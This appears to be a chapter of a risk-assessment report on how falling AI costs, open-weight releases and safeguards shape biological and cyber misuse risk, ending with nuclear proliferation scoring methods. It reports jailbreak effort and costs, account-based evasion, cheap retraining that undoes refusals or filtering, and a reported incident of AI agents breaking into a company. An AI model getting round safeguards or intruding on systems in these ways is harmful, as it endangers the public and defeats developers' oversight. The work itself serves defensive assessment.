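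Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds a much slower decline. Zhu combined thousands of benchmark scores into a single capability score for each model, then used 21,024 posted prices to estimate how the price of a given level of capability changed each month. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7), with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%.

The average posted price rose slightly over that period. Capability got cheaper because new models went on sale at about the same price as the weaker ones they surpassed. Half of the fall in the price of capability came in two months, February and September 2025, and there was no overall fall from January to July 2026.

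Zhu's central estimate ranges from 29% to 59% a year, depending on how the calculation handles errors in the capability scores and whether it includes six benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data.

The two studies' results differ partly because Epoch AI followed the cheapest model that reached a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the whole market. An attacker can choose the cheapest model that is good enough, so Epoch AI's approach is closer to what an assessor needs. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because Zhu also tracked the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability, and that price fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. The two studies also cover different periods and levels of performance, so both results could be correct.

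### Price per completed task

An attacker who wants to complete a task cares more about its total cost. Zhu reports an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI, who looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets. They estimate that the lowest cost of reaching a given level has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023, the same rate Epoch AI gave in a September 2026 article on the falling price of AI.

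Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected current and historical prices for running benchmarks in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. The price of reaching a given score fell by about five- to tenfold a year. To estimate how much of this came from better algorithms, they looked only at open models, to control for competition, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left a decline of about threefold a year.

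*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives more detail on those results. On one set of science questions, algorithms contributed 3.22-fold a year (90% interval 1.54 to 6.75) and hardware about 1.3-fold, for a combined rate of roughly fourfold a year.

The fourfold figure is probably the better guide when an attacker runs an open-weight model on private computers. Competition can reduce a provider's profit margin, but this attacker wasn't paying that margin. Competition also can't keep lowering prices indefinitely, because a provider can't keep selling below cost.

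Zhu's study doesn't show how quickly the cost per task falls. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result from an earlier version because the data did not establish it. The token counts came from a single measurement in summer 2026, and the prices covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's list of cheapest options.

Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the newest models rises 3-fold to 18-fold a year, because the models are larger and do more reasoning. An analysis published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, attributes the higher cost per task to models completing longer tasks. On tasks that a leading model completes half the time, the model costs roughly 3% of what a person would, and that share hasn't increased as models have improved.

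An assessor who tracks only how much the newest model costs to use might therefore conclude that AI-assisted attacks are getting more expensive, even though the price of any given attack is falling.

### Compute needed for training

A state that didn't want to rely on an outside provider might train its own model. The cost depends on how much computing power training needs and the price of that power. Hernandez and Brown (2020) pointed out in an early study of the subject, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply.

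*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) reports that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, an influential image classifier, fell by 97.7% between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. Another estimate for image classification is that the requirement halved every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, if hardware also gave 1.3 times as much computing power per dollar each year, the cost of training would fall about 3.3-fold a year.

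Language models are harder to compare over long periods because they soon get nearly every question right on older benchmarks. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) linked benchmarks of different difficulty with a statistical method that places models on one scale, even if they never took the same test. Researchers can then compare how much computing power different generations of models needed to reach the same level. Ho and colleagues' estimates of efficiency gains were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the gains in training and in running models as similar, at around threefold a year.

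Most attackers will never train a large model, but they may still benefit when training gets cheaper. If ten companies instead of two can afford to build a model with a dangerous ability, only one of them has to publish its weights for everyone else to avoid the cost of training.

### The open-weight lag

Researchers measure the open-weight lag by finding a closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) does this for cyberattacks, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates for both cyber and general ability.

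| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | General ability, for models that fit on a consumer graphics card | A year or less |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber ability | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
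| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

The general figures understate the lag in cyber ability, at least on Epoch AI's measures, so an assessor should use a figure for the specific capability being assessed. It is less clear whether the cyber lag is getting shorter. AISI found that it had shortened since 2025, but Epoch AI's later estimate is at the upper end of AISI's range. The two organisations used different tests, so the later estimate doesn't show that the lag has grown again.

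AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

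An open-weight model can be only a short time behind closed models and still be much less capable. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber work when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models. In April 2026, two of those closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in ability AISI had ever recorded. The closed models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before those jumps, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will make similar ones.

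When an open model catches up, the price can drop suddenly. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later. At a steady threefold decline per year, that 45-fold drop would take about three and a half years. On a similar comparison, GLM-5.2 was only about 2.5 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.6 ($6.12 against $15.17). These figures are based on advertised prices, and tasks that both models always solve are probably among the easier ones.

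### When an assessment expires

If the cost falls by the same factor every year, then

years until the route is affordable = ln(cost now ÷ attacker's budget) ÷ ln(yearly factor)

If a route costs $10 million and an attacker has $100,000, the cost has to fall a hundredfold before the attacker can afford it. If the cost falls threefold a year, this takes ln(100) ÷ ln(3), or about 4.2 years.

| Yearly fall in cost | Where the rate comes from | Years to reach $100,000 | Cost after three years |
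|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (40%) | Zhu, tokens across the market | 9.0 | $2.2 million |
| 3-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 4.2 | $370,000 |
| 5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, low end of the total | 2.9 | $80,000 |
| 10-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, high end of the total | 2.0 | $10,000 |
| 13-fold | Epoch AI, overall price of AI | 1.8 | $4,600 |
| 40-fold | Epoch AI, tokens at GPT-4's level | 1.2 | $160 |

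The route will still cost more than $100,000 in three years if its cost falls threefold a year, but not if it falls fivefold. Both rates come from Gundlach and colleagues, so two assessors could cite the same study and reach opposite conclusions. The difference matters because, on Righetti's estimate, about half of individuals could pay $100,000, while hardly anyone outside a wealthy organisation could pay $10 million.

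The last row shows why extending the fastest rates is risky. The cost would fall from $10 million to $160 in three years only if a trend from one milestone continued on a completely different task. Rates of 5- to 13-fold a year seem more reasonable for an attacker who rents models, and about fourfold for one who runs an open model privately. These rates are still very uncertain. The 90% interval for algorithmic progress alone is 1.54- to 6.75-fold a year, which puts the expiry date anywhere from 2.4 to 10.7 years away.

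The assessor should set the next review by the fast end of the range, because missing the expiry date could be much worse than checking too early. Zhu found that prices fell in steps when new models arrived, so a cheap new model or an open-weight release could bring the expiry date forward by years. Either should also prompt a review.

### Costs that do not follow software prices

The calculation assumes that the whole cost falls at the same rate, but laboratory work, which can make up most of the bill, needn't get cheaper when tokens do. If a route has a fixed part *F* and an AI part *A* that falls by a factor *r* each year, its cost after *t* years is

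cost = F + A ÷ rᵗ

If $2 million of the $10 million pays for a laboratory and its staff, the route will never cost less than that, however fast AI prices fall. If the fixed cost were $50,000 instead, the total would reach $100,000 after 4.8 years if AI prices fell threefold a year, or after 2.3 years if they fell tenfold a year. The size of the fixed cost can therefore matter more than the assumed rate of decline in AI prices.

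Some of the time a route takes may also be fixed. Cells take days to grow, equipment takes weeks to arrive, and failed experiments have to be repeated. A free model doesn't shorten these delays, although good advice might mean fewer failures.

The best direct evidence on whether AI reduces the need for hands-on skill is the 153-participant laboratory trial mentioned earlier, which found no significant difference in its main measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone for a set of laboratory tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. About 5.2% of the AI group (about four people) completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group (about five people).

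The results for individual tasks were a little more favourable to AI, with the AI group doing better on four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from AI making success about a quarter less likely to AI making it more than twice as likely.

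If each attempt costs the same, a success rate 1.4 times as high cuts the average laboratory cost per success by 29%, and one 2.62 times as high would cut it by 62%. Even the larger saving would be less than one year's fall in AI prices if they drop threefold a year, or 67%. It would also come from a single generation of models, and there is no evidence yet that it repeats every year.

The trial used models from mid-2025. Participants had free access to them, so lower prices for the same models would not have changed the result. How much more newer models would help depends on their ability, so an assessor who wants to know whether the laboratory part of a route is shrinking needs new trials with those models rather than price trends.

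### The value of delay

Some people conclude from these trends that cost never provides lasting protection, because many will later be able to do what only the richest can do now. They think an assessor who dismisses an expensive route is only postponing the problem.

The argument is strongest for attacks that need only a computer and much weaker where fixed costs are high. It also depends on prices continuing to fall, and they might not, at least for a while. According to a May 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, which could raise the price of hosted models. Zhu's index had already stopped falling by then. A pause would keep an assessment valid for longer, but assessors shouldn't count on one.

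Defenders can use the delay before open-weight models catch up with closed ones. While only closed models have a capability, their developers can restrict who uses it and give defenders a head start. For example, a hospital's software suppliers could use the best closed model to find and fix weaknesses before a ransomware group has an open model that can find them. AISI describes this delay as preparation time.

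The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose, with invented figures, that hospitals fix half of their remaining vulnerable systems every three months. After a lag of four months, 40% of the systems would still be vulnerable, and after seven months, 20%. If hospitals instead took a year to fix half of the remaining systems, the figures would be 79% and 67%, so the three extra months would help the faster hospitals much more.

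Publishing a fix for a weakness can also reveal the weakness to attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each. The developers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. Finding weaknesses early is therefore not enough to protect users if attackers can study a fix before most people have installed it.

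Open models help defenders as well. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in 2026. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware group can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

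Both points seem right, but for different defenders. A technology company with its own security team can use a new model almost as soon as it comes out, while a hospital may need months to update equipment that it can't switch off. An assessment that counts delay as protection should therefore compare the expected delay with the time that the likely victims need. If hospitals need two years to prepare and a route will take four years to become affordable, they have enough time, provided they start, but they don't if an open-weight release could make the route affordable in six months.

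## Does the extra effort that safeguards impose count as protection?

Attacks become affordable sooner as prices fall, but developers can try to delay them with safeguards. Most safeguards increase the hours of work, money or computing power needed to reach a dangerous capability, and few make it impossible to reach. Their value therefore depends on how many attackers will persist despite the extra effort and how much harm those attackers can do.

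### Hours of expert effort

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the strength of a hosted model's safeguards by how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way past the safeguards that works on many different harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 10 minutes for the older system and more than 7 hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

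Requiring seven hours of expert work slows a jailbreak but doesn't prevent it. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the answers it obtained were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. It doesn't seem to have published a newer figure in hours. In February 2026, however, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems, so expert hours may become a poor measure of the effort a jailbreak takes.

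The improvement is also uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the jailbreaking time at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models are not reliably better defended. When AISI compared models' scores on a general benchmark with their resistance to attack, the scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. AISI thinks the effort a developer puts into its defences matters most.

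The number of hours also depends on the test conditions. OpenAI gave AISI's testers unreleased prototypes of its biological safeguards and access to its monitoring models' reasoning, and switched off some enforcement. A real attacker would know less and could lose accounts, so results from such tests may understate the effort an attacker needs. AISI doesn't name the two systems in its comparison, so it is unclear whether this applies to the seven-hour figure.

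FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, measures this extra effort in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models and estimated what an attacker using its tools would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The estimate for Grok 4.5 was $58 across all domains and $24 for cyberattacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. For some models, a tester with expertise found about ten times as many jailbreaks.

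An attacker can choose among these models, so $14,000 of protection on one of them is worth little if a model with $58 of protection is good enough for the job. Some attackers do use several models. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that University of Cambridge researchers found Boko Haram militants had used models from five companies. Strong safeguards therefore protect most when the model is clearly more capable than its poorly defended competitors.

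### Closed accounts and shared methods

An hour spent attacking a hosted model carries more delay and risk than an hour spent on a private computer because the provider may be watching. In an invented example, an attacker loses an account after every half hour of attempts and needs two days to pass the identity checks for a new one. Seven hours of attempts then require 13 replacement accounts and take nearly four weeks. Buying more computing power won't shorten the wait, and each new account gives the provider another chance to connect the attempts and call the police.

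A higher refusal rate also gives more protection when the provider monitors accounts. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 12 tries per success instead of 2.4. The extra tries might take only a minute on a private computer, but on a monitored account each one gives the provider another reason to investigate.

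Providers do close accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks and biological misuse. Five of the case studies involved biological research that could have aided weapons development, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. These cases show that monitoring catches some people, but not what share of them, because Anthropic can't count the users it missed.

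Sharing a jailbreak reduces the average effort per user. If one expert spends seven hours finding it and a thousand people copy it, the search time averages about 25 seconds per person. AISI's seven-hour figure applies only to the person who finds the jailbreak, since everyone else just has to find the post and follow it. But a provider can read the same post and block the method, so a jailbreak that spreads widely may not work for long. One that circulates among a few trusted people could last much longer.

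### From measured effort to risk

To judge whether a given number of hours is enough, an assessor has to estimate how many attackers would give up. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) explains how a developer of a hosted AI assistant could do this. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The one in this paper concerns novices, defined as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who each spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

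The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
2. Paid testers try to get answers from the safeguarded assistant. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the time spent.
3. Another team measures how long it takes to replace a closed account. The developer adds that time to a tester's total whenever the tester would have lost an account.
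4. Experts estimate how much time novices are willing to invest, and how the chance of success rises with time, both without the assistant and with an unprotected version of it.
5. The developer delays the unprotected version's success curve by the time needed to evade the safeguards, then calculates how many novices would stop too soon.

The risk in each situation is

expected harm per year = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

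where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the harm from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how many people invest that much. Safeguards change only *p*. Suppose a novice makes *Q* requests a day, so *r* requests take *r* ÷ *Q* days without safeguards, and evading the safeguards for all of them takes another *E*(*r*) days. Then

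*p* with safeguards, at time (*r* ÷ *Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p* without safeguards, at time (*r* ÷ *Q*)

In other words, the novice reaches the same chance of success, but later. Subtracting the expected harm with no assistant gives the marginal risk.

Righetti's rough estimate that half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles gives a simple example. If 30 people a year will spend at least one month, about 30 ÷ *m* of them will last *m* months. Suppose a tenth of those who finish the work succeed, and that the work takes a year without AI but three months with an unprotected assistant. (Apart from the drop-out rate, these numbers are invented.)

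| Situation | Time needed | People who last | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 12 months | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 3 months | 10 | 1.00 |
| Safeguards add 7 hours | 3 months and 7 hours | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| Safeguards add 1 month | 4 months | 7.5 | 0.75 |
| Safeguards add 4 months | 7 months | 4.3 | 0.43 |
| Safeguards add 9 months | 12 months | 2.5 | 0.25 |

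A one-time effort of seven hours hardly matters to someone ready to work for three months. On this model, the 40-fold improvement that AISI measured would prevent about 1% of successes if novices were as quick as AISI's experts. It would prevent more than half if novices took a hundred times as long, since 700 hours is about four months of full-time work. Account closures could also spread the work over weeks, and a provider that keeps blocking the methods attackers find can make them repeat the effort.

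The same delay deters a smaller share of people when the route is already slow. Adding four months would stop 80% of the people willing to do a one-month project but only 14% of those willing to do a two-year project, because people willing to work for two years are already unusually patient.

In the last row of the table, the assistant saves attackers no time, so they would work without it, and stronger safeguards wouldn't reduce the risk further. If evasion took even longer, the equation could give a risk below the baseline, so an assessor should treat the baseline as the minimum.

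Clymer and colleagues also plan for safeguards that fail after release. Testers keep looking for weaknesses, and the developer fixes any serious one, or restricts access, within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, they simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly becomes available and that nobody can block. In their example, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit, because novices need time to use the help. The inputs are illustrative, but the example shows why this defence works better against slow routes, since an attack that took only a few days could cause harm before the developer responded.

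### Where the safety case could fail

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but they think a developer could choose cautious versions of all of them. Several of those versions would have to be very cautious.

The model fixes the number of attempts per year, and the simulation assumes a public jailbreak doesn't change it. Better odds of success might attract more people, as Righetti assumed when he doubled the number of attempts in two of his groups. If attempts doubled here, the risk would exceed the limit in less than three months. The model also treats attempts as independent, but one shared jailbreak could help every novice at the same time.

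Another assumption is that novices ask a safeguarded assistant for everything they would have asked an unprotected one. A sensible attacker might use the safeguarded assistant only for the few answers that save the most time and get the rest from a weaker AI model or a library. The attacker would then spend less time on evasion than the testers did. But the risk model includes only time. It leaves out the fear of arrest, which may deter a novice more than losing a few days, so it could underestimate the protection in this respect.

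The safety case's largest gap for costly routes is that it covers only novices. The developer has to claim that the assistant could raise the risk above the limit only by helping them. Anthropic could not easily claim this about Mythos 5, since it judged that the model without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic would need a second safety case with different testers, because testers who are better than novices at evading safeguards may not be better than a team with $5 million.

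The safety case also requires the safeguards to stay on. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that its filters against biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access. Outside vendors had screened them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many of those vendors could not have stopped even the less capable attackers in its threat model. For anyone who could get such a job, the hours of extra effort that testers had measured on the public product were irrelevant. A safety case should therefore count the effort needed for the easiest way to get access, which may bypass the safeguards.

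### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model can't close an attacker's account or block a jailbreak, because the attacker runs a private copy and can switch off any filters that came with it. If the developer releases a repaired version, the attacker can keep the old one. Almost the only obstacle the developer can still impose is the difficulty of modifying the model, and AISI reports that attackers can cheaply undo refusal training.

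One response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model during training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. Some learned from the full data and others from data without most texts on hazardous biology. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two suspect terms. In the stricter version, the team removed every flagged document, about 8–9% of the total. In the other, they used a small classifier to restore harmless flagged documents from the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

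The filtered models did much worse on multiple-choice biology questions used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with no observed loss of other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on relevant texts. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best earlier methods.

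That is a large improvement in steps, but it costs an attacker little money to overcome. By the usual approximation, training a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about nine hours on one H100 chip, or roughly $40 at the rental price in Wei and colleagues' study. That is about 0.05% of the original training, so a test under Anthropic's old 1% rule would have required about 18 times as much. The attacker would also have to collect the texts, which could be harder than renting the chip. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool.

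Before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead assumed that attackers would defeat the safeguards and asked what they could then do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an expert team with millions of dollars' worth of computing time but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training methods to produce a version that refused almost nothing, then trained it further in biology and cyberattacks.

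In biology, the modified model scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's internal tests, and about the same as o3 on average in tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On SecureBio's tests, it scored 3 to 5 points above the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Cyber training made little difference. Without hints, the model failed every simulated network attack, and Wallace and colleagues estimated it would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of professional-level hacking exercises. They thought a well-resourced attacker might manage that many tries on a private system, but that needing so many would deter anyone trying to stay hidden on a live one.

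According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach the high threshold in either area. They based this on the model's limited ability, even in the hands of a rich attacker, so the conclusion doesn't depend on how much it costs to remove a safeguard. Limited ability is a much firmer basis for releasing weights than that cost, though the tests had limits. Wallace and colleagues used fairly simple tools and little training data on real attacks. They also underestimated the rival models' worst-case abilities because they did not retrain those models. The approach will stop supporting releases once open-weight models become capable enough, and the team expects that even small ones may eventually reach the high threshold.

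Few developers have published a comparable test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model, to its authors' knowledge, with reported results from hostile retraining before release. It also warns that even if a model resists thousands of training steps, running that many may take an attacker only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Comparing defences has been difficult because each research team chose its own attacks and measures. *TamperBench* (2026) offers a common set of nine attacks, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models. Assessors could make better use of results measured in training steps if researchers also converted them into money, time and skill.

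### When only one actor has to pay

The high cost of modifying a model may offer little protection once someone publishes the modified copy. If retraining an open-weight model costs $1 million and running the modified copy costs $100, only actors with $1 million can use this route at first. Once one of them publishes a copy, anyone with $100 can use it. An assessor who compares each actor's budget with $1 million will be right before publication but will greatly undercount the actors who can use the route afterwards.

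The chance that somebody does the extra work and publishes the result can be high even if few would do it. If 200 teams could afford the work and each had a 1% chance of publishing within a year, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. None of them would need to intend harm. Wallace and colleagues note that people have published versions of many open models with the refusals removed, including one from Perplexity, an AI search company. They add that training a model for ordinary science or security work could also give it dangerous skills as a by-product.

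People are less likely to publish a model trained specifically for an attack than one with a general modification, such as the removal of refusals. A group that spent $1 million on training it would have good reasons to keep it secret, and the people able to do the work might worry about prosecution. A one-time cost therefore protects better against specialised modifications than against general ones. Even with a published model, each user still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill for a biological attack.

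### Deterring most attackers or selecting the best

People who defend safeguards that make misuse harder but not impossible argue that stopping most attackers is a large gain even if a few get through. AISI takes roughly this position. It doubts that every dangerous model will have good safeguards, but thinks strong ones on the most capable and widely used systems can give defenders time to prepare, which it calls an "adaptation buffer". Critics reply that any safeguard that enough effort can defeat will let through the most capable attackers, who are the ones to worry about most.

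Both can be right, because safeguards can leave attackers who are more dangerous on average and still result in far fewer successful attacks. In the actor-budget model's invented figures, a thousand poorer actors produce 0.5 successes a year and ten richer, more capable ones produce 0.03. If safeguards stop 95% of the poorer actors and none of the richer ones, total successes fall by about 90%, from 0.53 to 0.055 a year, while the richer actors' share rises from 6% to 55%.

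If every success does equal harm, the safeguards have removed most of the risk. With the unequal harms used earlier, $10 million for a poorer actor's success and $10 billion for a richer one's, the safeguards reduce expected damage by less than 2%, and the critics are nearly right. But if the richer actors would succeed almost as often without the model, the safeguards have still removed much of the risk the model added. The dispute therefore depends mostly on how much AI helps people who are already capable, and Anthropic's judgement about Mythos 5 suggests that this help is no longer slight.

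Capable attackers also behave differently from the novices in Clymer and colleagues' model. Anthropic warns, in a passage quoted by Common Dreams, that sophisticated actors know AI companies are looking for them and disguise dangerous work as legitimate science. Extra hours of work won't stop a well-funded laboratory with a plausible reason for its questions. Vetting users might stop it, and The Irish Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all vet people before giving them access to certain advanced capabilities. But a state programme could have scientists with genuine university posts apply on its behalf.

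## How do nuclear proliferation assessments score time, cost and difficulty?

People who study nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states, have long had to assess routes to a bomb that are slow and expensive but possible. In the 1970s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the US Department of Energy each ran a large study of how to make civilian nuclear power less useful to a state that wanted a bomb. Both concluded that no technical arrangement would stop a determined state. Several groups have since published methods for estimating how hard each route is.

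The Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011) contains one of the most developed methods for assessing proliferation risk. The forum is a group of countries that cooperate on designs for future reactors, and the method is meant to help designers make those reactors the least attractive route to a weapon.

### From the actor to the most vulnerable pathway

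*Proliferation resistance* is how hard it is for a state to obtain a weapon through a nuclear system it hosts. (The forum assesses theft and sabotage by outsiders separately, with different measures.) Analysts proceed in six steps.

1. Define the actor and its strategy. Analysts describe the state's skills, money, uranium and industry, and whether it wants one crude device or a reliable arsenal. The state might secretly divert material, secretly misuse a declared plant, do either openly, or build hidden plants.
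2. Divide the nuclear system into elements, such as a reactor, a fuel store or a transport link.
3. List the targets, meaning any material, equipment or process the state could use. The list has to include waste, however little nuclear material it normally contains.
4. Build pathways from the targets. A pathway runs from acquiring material, through processing it, to making a weapon, and each of these stages has one or more segments.
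5. Estimate six measures for the segments and combine them to describe the whole pathway.
6. Compare the pathways and identify the most vulnerable ones.

The forum's working group tried the method on an imaginary site with four sodium-cooled reactors, a fuel store and a reprocessing plant. *Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection Evaluation Methodology Development and Applications* (Bari, Peterson and colleagues, 2009) reports that analysts could find targets and plausible pathways systematically, and that a few measures and segments tended to determine the result once the state's strategy was fixed.

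### The six measures

The forum gives an example scale for each measure. "Very high" means that a pathway is very resistant to proliferation, so pathways with this rating are the least attractive to the state.

| Measure | Very low | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical difficulty: chance of technical failure | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
| Cost: yearly share of the state's military budget | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–100% | Over 100% |
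| Time: from the first action on the pathway | Under 3 months | 3 months–1 year | 1–10 years | 10–30 years | Over 30 years |
| Fissile material type: how attractive the material is for a weapon | Highly enriched uranium | Weapons-grade plutonium | Reactor-grade plutonium | "Deep-burn" plutonium | Low-enriched uranium |
| Detection probability: chance that safeguards detect the activity | 0–5% | 5–25% | 25–75% | 75–95% | 95–100% |
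| Detection resource efficiency: gigawatt-years of electricity per inspector-day | Under 0.01 | 0.01–0.04 | 0.04–0.1 | 0.1–0.3 | Over 0.3 |

Analysts may choose other scales to suit the threat. The ratings for material reflect which materials a state would prefer to use, rather than which would work. Deep-burn plutonium has been recycled through reactors until it is less suitable for weapons. The forum rates its proliferation resistance as "high", but warns that a state could still make a weapon from it.

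Suppose a state with a military budget of $2 billion a year has a pathway with two segments, acquiring material and processing it. The figures in the table below are invented.

| | Acquisition | Processing | Whole pathway | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of technical failure | 10% | 30% | 37% | Medium |
| Cost | $50 million | $750 million | $800 million | Low |
| Time | 1 month | 3 years 11 months | 4 years | Medium |
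| Chance of detection | 60% | 50% | 80% | High |

The total cost is the sum of the two segments' costs. The total time is also a sum if one segment has to follow the other, but not if they can overlap. If the segments are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − (0.9 × 0.7), or 37%, and the chance of detection is 1 − (0.4 × 0.5), or 80%.

The cost rating depends on how long the project takes. An $800 million project spread over four years costs $200 million a year, or 10% of the military budget. If the same spending were spread over ten years, the yearly share would be 4%, and the rating would fall to "very low". If it were all spent in one year, the share would be 40%, and the rating would be "medium". A state can therefore make an expensive route affordable by going slowly, so an analyst who looked only at the cost rating would think the slower project was easier.

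The ratings also depend on the actor. For a state that spends $20 billion a year on its military, $200 million is 1% of that budget. Technical difficulty varies by state too, and the forum expects it to fall over time as states learn.

A time estimate can be misleading if the reader doesn't know what point it is measured from. The forum suggests that recovering plutonium from irradiated material might take 3 to 12 months, but only if the plant for doing so already exists. It therefore expects analysts to say what they assume the country has already done. Doing the same would help with AI routes, because retraining a model may take hours for someone who already has the data and software, and months for someone who doesn't.

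### What analysts may leave out

Analysts using the forum's method assess what would happen if a state tried to build a weapon, without estimating the chance that it will try. Because the results are "contingent on the challenge occurring", an analyst can't give a pathway a better rating by arguing that the state has no interest in it.

This rule separates judgements about a reactor's design, which may stay the same for decades, from judgements about the government that controls it, which can change in a day. But it also means the results don't measure how large the risk is. To estimate the risk from resistance, assessors also have to estimate how often actors will try, as in the actor-budget model.

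Opinions about likelihood can also re-enter the assessment at the first step, when analysts and their sponsors choose which threats to study. Any threat they leave out will be missing from the results. The forum recommends outside review of that choice.

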